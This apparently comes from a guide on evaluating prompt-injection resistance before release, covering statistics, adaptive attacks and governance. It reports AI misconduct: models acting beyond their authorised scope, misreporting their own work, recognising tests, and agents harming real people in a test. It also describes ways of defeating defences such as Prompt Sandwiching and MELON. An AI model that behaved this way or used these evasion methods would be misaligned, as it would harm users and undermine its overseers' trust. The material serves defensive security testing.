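Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n when n is large. For 300 attempts, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%.

The limit means only that an assistant with a true rate above 1% would pass such a test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. To work out that chance, the company would also need a view, formed before the test, of how likely various rates were.

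The calculation also assumes that all 300 attempts were independent, and they weren't. The five attempts at each scenario used the same email and the same request. If the assistant ignores an email once, it will probably ignore it the other four times. In the extreme case, every email either always works or never does, so the last four attempts at each scenario add no information. Then n is 60, which raises the limit to 4.9%.

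The company's first round suggests that the right limit is between 1% and 4.9%. In that round, 12% of the 500 attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 36 of the 50 scenarios would have had at least one success in ten tries. Only 20 did, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. But results still varied between attempts at the same scenario, since those 20 averaged three successes in ten. If five attempts at one scenario are worth about two independent ones, n is 120 and the limit is 2.5%. The company doesn't know the right conversion, so it should quote 4.9%, which holds however closely the five attempts are related.

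The cautious limit is much higher for any single path. The 60 scenarios cover eight paths, with seven or eight scenarios each, and the limit for a path with seven is 35%. So the company has fairly good evidence that the assistant resists this mixture of attacks, but very little about any one path, such as instructions in a customer record that alter another customer's record. If the company worries most about that path, it should write far more scenarios for it.

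These limits apply only to attacks like the ones the testers wrote. The testers couldn't sample attacks at random, as a pollster samples voters, because nobody has a list of all possible malicious emails. Two people wrote the 60 scenarios in 40 hours, and if neither of them thought of a particular trick, the formula gives no limit on how often that trick would work.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

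A rate of 1% sounds low, but a criminal can send 100 emails almost as cheaply as one. If each has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1% and k is 100, the chance of at least one break is 63%. The clean run is therefore compatible with an assistant that a persistent attacker would probably break within 100 emails. For the chance of a break in 100 emails to be no more than 5%, p would have to be about 0.05%, and the company would need about 5,800 clean, independent attempts to support that claim.

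Developers of large models sometimes publish attack success rates by number of attempts in a system card, the document on tests and safeguards that they release with a model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates for Anthropic's model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, in tests by the security company Gray Swan. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% after 100, which is far too high.

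The same gap appears in later results. The table adds figures from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The Opus 5 card also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, as reported | Several attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
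| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula's estimates are too high because it assumes every scenario is equally hard. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 7.8% chance of success in 60% of scenarios and no chance in the other 40%. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but an attacker breaks 33% of scenarios within ten attempts and 60% within 100, very close to the reported figures. By then, nearly every scenario that can be broken has been, so further attempts add almost nothing.

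In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, the model operated a computer through its screen while an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts at any given scenario. It did so in only one of the 14, or 7%.

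A real attacker can concentrate on the one scenario that works instead of spreading attempts evenly over all 14, so this result should not be reassuring. In that scenario, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, and at that rate a break is almost certain within 100 tries. The email company should therefore treat several successes in one scenario as more urgent than the same number spread across many.

The 63% figure for Opus 4.5 is not settled, though the shape of the curve is still a good illustration. According to Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic and Gray Swan found and corrected grading errors in the older benchmark. That card puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after 100 attempts, counting only instructions hidden in outside data. The 63% may also include direct attacks by the user, so the grading errors may not explain the whole difference.

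Many developers don't publish enough to make such a comparison. A mid-2026 survey by VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection rates for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks. Google had published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. A customer can't tell from a single score how likely an attacker's tenth try is to work.

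### How much stronger attackers find

The statistical limits hold only if the attacker stays the same. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used stronger attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They tailored the attacks to each defence's design. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

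In each round of their automated attacks, a program proposes an attack, scores the system's response and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. In the search version, a language model repeatedly rewrites the best attacks. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model is trained on what succeeds. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand, and they manually checked successful attempts to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the scorer.

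| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a tuned warning | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign; every case for the others |
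| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% for three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Uses a secret task to detect whether outside text has taken over the model | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% to 95% for MELON |

Far fewer attacks had succeeded in fixed tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a public test suite, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

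Some of the successful attacks were simple. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The attackers presented their own task as a step required before the user's request, so repeating the request did not help. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The attackers added a line telling any system writing a summary to ignore their instructions.

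On a subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time.

This attacker had advantages that some real attackers would lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and when attacking the filters they gave the program the detector's confidence scores. A stranger emailing the assistant would see neither its filters nor its replies. But the search attack reached a 76% success rate against MELON without using any knowledge of the defence, and an attacker who can open an account with a product can practise on it in private. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, rather than what resources that would take, so their figures don't estimate how often customers will be attacked. None of the 12 defences was a hard limit in ordinary software, as the email company's approval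 rule is.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a similar jump on a single model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes its tests of an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. After CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for this model, the rate rose to 81%.

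The testers developed those attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in a simulated office and measured the success rate on the rest. Using separate tasks matters because anyone who tries many attacks on the same few tasks will eventually find one that works there by luck. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings (travel, banking and a workplace chat service), so a real attacker may not need to know the details of the target.

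CAISI then took five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the formula for repeated attempts would give almost 100%, so here too some tasks were much harder than others. The tasks also differed in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. CAISI notes that the malicious program task succeeded often and was seriously dangerous, which can't be seen from the 57% average.

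The largest of these early studies was a public competition. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios for a share of $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. Competitors could attack as the user or hide instructions in data that the agent read.

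The competition's success rate was about 3%, 13% or 100%, depending on the unit. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues' main figure is higher, at 12.7%, because they divided successes by user sessions, and one session could contain many attempts. For hidden instructions alone, the rate by session was 27.1%. Counted by model and kind of bad behaviour, the rate was 100%, because competitors eventually got every model to produce every kind they tried.

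Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack made a model break its rules for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. After ten attacks, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Because these attacks had already worked on some model, the figures apply to an attacker with a very good collection of known tricks rather than a beginner.

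### Do the older figures still hold?

Attack success rates have fallen sharply for the best models. Anthropic no longer reports the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. When Anthropic last used it, in May 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 9.6% of cases after 100 attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later competition, in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met conditions on concealing it. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. As in the earlier competition, no model resisted every attack. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights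 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the most widely usable attacks exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions.

For the newer benchmark, Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Given fifteen attempts, the attacks broke Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, in 43.9%. Anthropic ran this comparison of its own model with its rivals' models, and it tested the rivals' models through public services that may have had extra safeguards. Even so, the results show that current models are not equally safe and that at least some fail less often than the models of early 2025.

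The gap between weak and strong attackers has held up better than the measured success rates. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports a test in which Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each computer-use scenario. With extended reasoning on, the model resisted every attempt. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. By February 2026 Gray Swan had supplied a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in the same mode on 28.0% of single attempts and, within 200 attempts, in 78.6% of scenarios.

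If the original test had 14 scenarios, as the percentages suggest, the formula would have put the upper limit at 0.1% counting by attempt and 19% counting by scenario. Even the more cautious limit of 19% turned out to be far too low, because the calculation, though correct, applied only to the first attacker.

Something similar happened with coding. In February, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6. By May, the standard Shade could not break Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic had Gray Swan train a new attacker on earlier ones. That attacker broke Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of the coding scenarios within 200 attempts. Two months later, it broke Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%), and only 0.56% of its attempts succeeded. Part of that improvement may be because the attacker was trained on older models and not on Opus 5.

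Anthropic had also planned a live contest in which people would attack Opus 5 directly, but it was still setting this up when it published the card. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public contest of this kind, with large prizes, that targets agents in the form customers use. Such contests are the best remedy found so far for weak attackers, but a small company can rarely afford one.

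The email company can do this on a smaller scale. Its two testers never adjusted their attacks during the run, which made them fairly weak attackers. They could use half of their 40 hours to practise on a copy of the assistant, changing each attack after seeing how it responds, and then run the finished attacks on scenarios they had not practised on. The practice attempts shouldn't be counted in the formula, because each depends on the one before and the attacker improves along the way. Separating practice from measurement, as CAISI did, provides final attempts that can be counted.

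### When the scorer is wrong

An upper limit is also valid only if the scorer detects every success. If the email company's script missed half of all successful attacks, the limits would roughly double, from 1% to 2% by attempt and from 4.9% to almost 10% by scenario. A scorer can also count a harmless email as a leak, but the company would soon notice these false alarms because somebody reads the reported successes. Missed leaks are more dangerous because they stay hidden unless somebody also reads the apparent failures.

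Many testers use a language model as the scorer because a simple program cannot judge, for example, whether a paragraph gives useful help to a criminal. Nasr and colleagues warn that the same kind of tricks can fool both these scorers and the systems they judge. In the 2025 competition, automated judges gave the first verdict, and human experts at the British institute were available for appeals. Competitors have reason to appeal only when a judge overlooks their success, not when it wrongly credits them with one. Zou and colleagues applied a stricter automated judge before choosing attacks for their benchmark.

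In an early test of its browser extension, Anthropic knowingly used a grading model that sometimes counted failed attacks as successes but missed almost no real successes. Such errors make the product look slightly worse than it is, which is better in a security test than making it look safer. Anthropic's later browser tests use a program that checks whether the harmful action took place, as the email company's script does.

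A simple way to check a scorer is to run it on attacks that are known to have worked. The company still has the transcripts of the 60 successful attempts from its first round. If the current script detects the leak in all 60, the formula for zero successes can be applied to the scorer's misses, and gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of leaks it would miss. This limit holds only for leaks of the same kind, so the company should also write some that are harder to detect, such as a salary list translated into French or spread over three messages.

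### A test setting unlike the real one

Sometimes an attack fails only because it never reached the model. Suppose the assistant stopped reading before the malicious email in 100 of the 300 attempts, perhaps because it had already found what the user asked for. The company can't learn from those attempts whether the assistant would have obeyed the email. Excluding them reduces n to 200 and raises the more optimistic limit from 1% to 1.5%. In several of its browser tests, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model had seen, and for its newer set it chose web pages where the model always sees the attack.

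Other differences make a test harsher than real life. Anthropic gives its automated attackers many attempts at each scenario and lets them adapt their attacks to the test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may get them caught. Anthropic therefore expects attacks to succeed less often in actual use. This expectation is plausible for a company's private system, but less so for a popular product.

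Safeguards also complicate the comparison between test and product. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browsing agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. With extended reasoning on and no safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts succeeded. None succeeded with auto mode, which screens both incoming text and outgoing actions. The upper limits on the true success rate with auto mode are about 0.2% by attempt and 2.3% by scenario. Professional red-teamers found the attacks, but apparently before Opus 5 existed, because Anthropic had described a set of the same size in May. The test is good evidence that auto mode stops strong existing attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop people who set out to defeat it.

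The email company's test was harsher than real use in one way, because its scripted user approved everything, but it was probably milder in others. An invented mailbox may hold 30 tidy messages, while a real one holds 40,000, including forwarded chains where it is hard to tell who wrote what. The company can bring the test closer to real use by testing the exact build it plans to release, filling the mailbox with messages as long and messy as real ones, and then attacking a few volunteers' accounts with their consent. Some difference will remain, because the company doesn't know what its customers will connect to the assistant.

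### Chance differences between runs

If each attack on the assistant had a 0.5% chance of succeeding and the attempts were independent, about 22% of 300-attempt runs would record no successes. A competitor with an equally secure product might, by chance, publish two successes while the email company publishes none.

When a test has only 14 scenarios, one more broken scenario raises the measured rate by seven percentage points. In tests of Opus 4.8 operating a computer, the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts was 50.0% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic traced the rise to a single success in a scenario that previously had none in 200 attempts. A similar apparent setback with Opus 5 came from one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

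Testers can reduce the effect of chance more by adding new scenarios than by repeating existing ones. If the email company doubled its scenarios to 120 and kept five attempts at each, the cautious limit would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. Doubling the attempts to ten per scenario instead would leave the limit at 4.9%. Testers often add repetitions anyway, probably because new scenarios take more work.

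Chance probably doesn't explain the company's drop from 10 successes in 500 attempts to none in 300. If the true success rate had stayed at 2%, the chance of 300 independent attempts all failing would have been only about 0.2%. But the second test used different attacks as well as a different version of the assistant, so the company cannot attribute the improvement to its wider approval rule. It would have to run the new attacks on the old version to find out.

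### Attacks that the model has seen before

A model trained on published attacks may score very well against those attacks and poorly against new ones. MetaSecAlign is the clearest example, since AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. A developer can train on test attacks without meaning to, because public test items spread across the internet and can get into training data.

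The usual remedy is to keep the test secret. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard for their benchmark, and Anthropic keeps its 129 browser scenarios out of training. But secrecy can also make failures harder to diagnose. When Opus 4.6 did worse on the older benchmark with extended reasoning (21.7% after 100 attempts) than without it (14.8%), Anthropic could not find the cause because it could not see the scenarios or the model's answers. An outside tester can avoid this problem by showing the developer a few failures after the test and then replacing those scenarios.

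Practice can help the attacker too. Anthropic's automated coding attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it was then tested on. This probably makes the models look weaker than they would against the same attacker in an unfamiliar setting.

The email company's own scenarios are new, so its supplier can't have trained on them yet. But every test sends the full text of the attacks to the supplier's model. The company should make sure its contract forbids the supplier to train on this text, or the next clean run may be much weaker evidence.

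### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers, so even a large and well-scored run could give too favourable a picture. Testers can check whether a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in fewer than 10% of Anthropic's simulated conversations about its behaviour, and Opus 5 did so less often than several earlier models, for reasons Anthropic doesn't know. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down. When Anthropic examined Opus 5's internals, it found cases where the model seemed to consider how a grader would see its actions, though its written reasoning didn't mention a grader. Testers can partly address the problem by studying the model's internals where they have access, comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use, and removing obvious clues. In the email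 assistant's test, one such clue is the string of random characters in the middle of a salary file. An invented employee with an unusual name and an exact salary would be just as easy for the script to find and much harder for the model to recognise as part of a test.

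## How does a run enter the release decision, and who checks it?

The email company has a clean run of 300 attempts and knows roughly how much it proves. Someone must now decide whether to release the version of the assistant that has the customer database. The run can affect that decision only if the company has settled in advance how the testers' findings reach that person and which results would stop the launch.

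### From transcript to decision

A run with no successful attacks involves little of this process, so a better example is the ten leaks that remained after the company's first fix. In those leaks, the assistant pasted the salaries into the body of a message. The company launched its first version with that weakness, and whoever approved the launch accepted the risk, perhaps without knowing about it.

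When a tester finds a leak, a colleague should confirm it before anyone argues about it. The colleague checks that the mail server's log also shows the message leaving and that the test user had no unusual permissions, then repeats the attack on a fresh copy of the assistant. Confirmation takes many repeats because the five weak scenarios leaked in only two of ten attempts on average. At that rate, three repeats would all miss the leak about half the time, so a report of "could not reproduce" after three tries is weak evidence against it. With 14 repeats, the chance of seeing the leak again is about 96%.

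The team then grades severity, or how bad the result would be if a real attacker achieved it, separately from how often the attack works. Under the EU Code by Samwald and colleagues, developers estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". For a product, it helps to ask what the attacker gets, how many customers one attack can reach, what the victim has to do, and whether the company can undo the damage. The salary leak is serious because the victim only has to ask for a summary of the morning's mail, and the company can't undo the disclosure.

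| Severity | Example | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An email changes a customer's bank details without any question to the user | No release until a fix passes its retest |
| High | An email gets the salary file sent out | The same, unless a restriction closes the path |
| Medium | An email gets a few subject lines sent out | Release can go ahead with a dated plan for the fix |
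| Low | An email puts a rude remark into a summary | The team records it and fixes it when convenient |

The company should write this table before testing, and someone whose launch doesn't depend on the result should apply it. Otherwise, people are likely to downgrade "high" findings to "medium" in the week before a launch.

The fix for the salary leak was the wider approval rule, so the retest should combine the regression suite with adaptive attacks on that rule. OpenAI describes the same combination for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. It reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds as regression tests, then attacked the model with its latest automated red-teaming tools.

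The email company's scripted user approves every request, so a leak in the retest would still go through even if the rule interrupted it. The clean run is therefore evidence about the model but almost none about the rule. The team should run the attacks again with a script that refuses every request, because any leak in that run would mean that the assistant never asked for approval.

Next, someone writes down the residual risk in terms specific enough to be proved wrong. "The remaining risk is low" is too vague for that. A better statement for the new version would be: "A stranger who writes to a customer record may be able to get private data sent out. All 60 of our attack scenarios failed, but up to 4.9% of similar ones might work, and some users will approve the message without reading it."

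A named person then approves, restricts, delays or refuses the release, and signs the decision. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a similar record for company boards that review AI strategies, listing the evidence for each assumption, the decision, and the events that would reopen it. Nobody has tested the proposal in a real company, and it concerns business plans rather than attacks, but such a record takes very little work to keep.

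Whoever signs off on a release should have the authority to stop it and as little as possible to lose by stopping it. The EU Code lets a head of product be responsible for a model's risks, but a different member of management, such as a chief risk officer, must monitor them, and that person can't also run research or product. In a small firm the managing director may have to sign, in which case the security lead should attach a written opinion that nobody else can edit.

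### Setting the pass mark before the run

Suppose the managing director had written on the test plan, some days before 1 December, that the upper 95% limit on the attack success rate must not exceed 2%. The run then produced no successes in 300 attempts. The assistant passes if the company treats the attempts as independent, which gives a limit of 1%, but fails if the company counts scenarios instead, which gives a limit of 4.9%.

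By this point the company has announced a launch date and spent its marketing budget, so someone will argue for counting attempts. A ceiling set in advance does not prevent this unless it specifies the unit. The plan should also have already set the confidence level, the attackers' budget, the rule for discarding attempts and the consequence of failing.

The company should use the more cautious figure, so the assistant has failed. To pass, it would need 149 scenarios with no successful attack, 89 more than the current 60. Two testers wrote those 60 in 40 hours, so the remaining 89 would take them about 60 hours.

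The company can add the 89 new scenarios to the old 60, provided that the assistant hasn't changed and that one successful attack in any of the 149 counts as a failure. It can't keep running new batches of 149 until one passes. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 2% passes a given batch about one time in 20, so it would eventually pass if the company ran enough batches.

A pass mark this strict also holds back good products. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% by scenario, a quarter of the ceiling, would get through 149 scenarios without a successful attack only 47% of the time. If the plan allows one success in 236 scenarios, the same assistant passes 67% of the time, and one at the 2% ceiling still passes less than 5% of the time. The company can choose either plan, but it has to choose before the run, because moving to the second plan after seeing a success in the first would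 lower the standard. The scenario that succeeded would still need a severity grade and probably a fix.

A pass mark fixed in advance should be a minimum, because a test may reveal something nobody foresaw. A single transcript might expose a new way out of the system that matters more than any percentage. The person who signs can refuse an assistant that passes, but needs to give a written reason, for others to read, to release one that fails.

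The 2% ceiling is also arbitrary. An attacker who tries 100 independent scenarios, each with a 2% chance of working, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The ceiling makes sense only if something else limits the damage when an attack works.

### What the company could release meanwhile

Although the assistant failed its test, the company can release a version without the dangerous paths instead of shelving it for the weeks that more testing might take. The earlier diagram of the trust boundaries showed eight of these paths.

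| Restriction | Paths it closes | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read the customer database but not change it | The two that end in a changed record | Correcting a phone number by asking |
| It can write only to colleagues, with no links or images | The six that send data out | Emailing clients |
| It cannot see text that outsiders put into customer records | The four that begin in a customer record | Summaries of new enquiries |
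| Only a few volunteer firms get it | None | Access, for everyone else |

The first two restrictions together close all eight paths, so a company could defend releasing the assistant now if it imposed both, enforced them in ordinary software rather than in the prompt, and ran a short test of each.

The volunteer launch is the weakest choice here. It reduces the number of possible victims, but a stranger can email a volunteer as easily as anyone else. Restricting who can use a system works better when the danger comes from users. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, giving its most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers first and planning wider access for defenders later.

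A restriction also needs a condition for lifting it, such as 149 clean scenarios. Without one, the sales team will keep asking for the missing feature until somebody gives in and lifts the restriction.

### The safety case

A safety case sets out a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, the argument for that claim, and the evidence behind each step. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. They are useful for AI because they show how much of the argument a test supports.

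The email company might claim that a stranger who can send an email or fill in the enquiry form will succeed in at most 2% of scenarios like those tested.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The drawing shows every way in and out | The drawing, and an attempt to prove it wrong | Exits that hardly look like exits |
| The model rarely obeys a stranger | The run of 300 attempts | A limit of 4.9%, and two attackers who never adjusted their attacks |
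| When it does obey, the rule asks the user | The run with a script that refuses | Users who approve everything |
| Customers get the version that the team tested | Build number and fixed model version | A silent update by the supplier |

The run supports only one of these rows. The company can use the safety case to check whether the approval rule makes up for the run's shortfall. If its users refuse dangerous requests as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's study did (13.6%), the rule lowers the limit from 4.9% to about 4.2%, which is still more than twice the ceiling.

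A safety case can also mislead, because the people who write it usually want the system released and can make a weak argument look orderly. One remedy is to ask a colleague to write the opposing case from the same records, arguing that the assistant is unsafe.

### What the EU Code asks for

Developers that sign the EU Code must write something very close to a safety case, under the heading "Reasons for proceeding". They must justify in detail why they accept the model's systemic risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also explain how they made the decision, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced it.

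The developer sets the acceptance criteria earlier, in its Safety and Security Framework. For the main systemic risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, and at least one tier has to be above what the model has reached. The safety margin has to allow for missed flaws, evaded safeguards, and abilities that improve after the assessment. Samwald and colleagues also mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

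That last factor is demanding for security evaluations. A margin of a few percentage points would not have covered the rise in attack success rate from zero to 78.6% when a stronger attacker was used against Claude Opus 4.5. For prompt injection, a restriction that still holds when the model obeys the attacker is probably a better margin than a lower limit on the acceptable attack success rate.

If the risks aren't acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

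The developer decides whether to release the model. The AI Office receives the developer's full reasoning by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office has an interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith. The office therefore has little chance to object before release, though it can still act afterwards.

The email company could state in a few lines that its argument would no longer hold if the supplier replaced the model, if someone stole data from a similar assistant through a customer record, or if the company found in its logs that users approve nearly every request.

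### Who should run or check the test?

So far the company has tested its own product and judged the result. Outsiders can do either job, with different strengths.

| Who | Access | Skill | Independence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Complete, including past failures | Knows the product, but may share its designers' blind spots | Weak | Can start at the design stage, but works to the launch date |
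| Hired evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Has attacked many products | Moderate, as it wants to be hired again | Often days or weeks |
| Auditor | Records and staff, rarely the system itself | Good at checking procedures, less so at attacking | Depends on who chooses and pays | Often arrives after the test |
| Government institute | Can be very deep, but often needs the developer's consent | High for hacking and weapons | No fee from the developer, but exposed to politics | Enough for a few frontier models |

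Janssen gives a useful list of signs that a review isn't independent, including reviewers who report to the person promoting the project, managers who can narrow the scope or edit the findings, and a rule against reporting that someone refused access. These signs also apply to security evaluations. A company can avoid most of them while using its own staff if the red team reports to someone other than the head of product.

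The EU Code requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own team. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An ordinary fee may be compatible with that, but a firm that gets most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this requirement. The evaluators control publication of their findings, within confidentiality limits, and the developer can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. Evaluators may also get access to the model's internal signals and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

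A developer needs no outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The second is when it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A developer that wants to avoid outside testing could write a call that few people would answer, but it has to justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can ask who applied.

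Under the Code, evaluators need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the email company's testers had 20 hours each. A small product doesn't need a month of testing, but an evaluator who gets the model on Thursday for a Monday launch can do little more than run old attacks.

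Auditors do a different job from evaluators. An auditor of the email company would check whether the 2% ceiling was set before the run, whether the 300 transcripts match the published total, and whether the person who signed had seen the near misses. These checks would not uncover a new attack. An evaluator might find a successful attack in an afternoon but never learn that the company had ignored the same finding in June.

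American lawmakers have become more interested in audits. Illinois will require them from 2028, so no developer will need one under that law for more than a year. California's register of auditors can keep out firms with no relevant skills, but it can't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also promises an outside auditor, but the one-page document leaves much of what the auditor should check unspecified. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and there is no settled standard for attacks on AI products.

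Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, gets models with safeguards switched off and works with developers to fix what it finds. In December 2025, the government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's red team could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations.

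Government testers can also cause accidents. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Deep access makes a tester more useful but also makes its mistakes more dangerous, so any outside tester should have to show that it can contain the system it tests.

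The email company is too small to interest a government institute. It would get the most from using its own team, hiring an evaluator for a week, and having a customer's security staff read the record.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI made two release decisions in 2026 that show how much tests can influence a release. Both depended on concerns about what a model might do on its own while carrying out a task, rather than on prompt injection.

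OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but on 28 September it announced that it had shelved the release after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the unauthorised behaviour.

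In this case a test clearly changed a decision, although the testers were the company's own staff. OpenAI cancelled a major launch the day before its annual developer conference, which it is unlikely to have done just to look careful. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

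But outsiders don't know what standard the model failed to meet. Jain said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. Without knowing the tests, the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set its criterion before the run or decided afterwards that the results looked bad.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. The fault may have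 been much milder this time, or OpenAI may have become more tolerant of it, and a published criterion would have shown which.

The same card records a smaller finding that led to a change before release. Tests showed that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

### GPT-6 Astra: a warning that did not stop a release

In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test its capabilities. AISI, one of the testers, had access to the model before the public did. In a simulation, AISI gave the model security work with a limited scope and watched whether the model attacked anything outside that scope.

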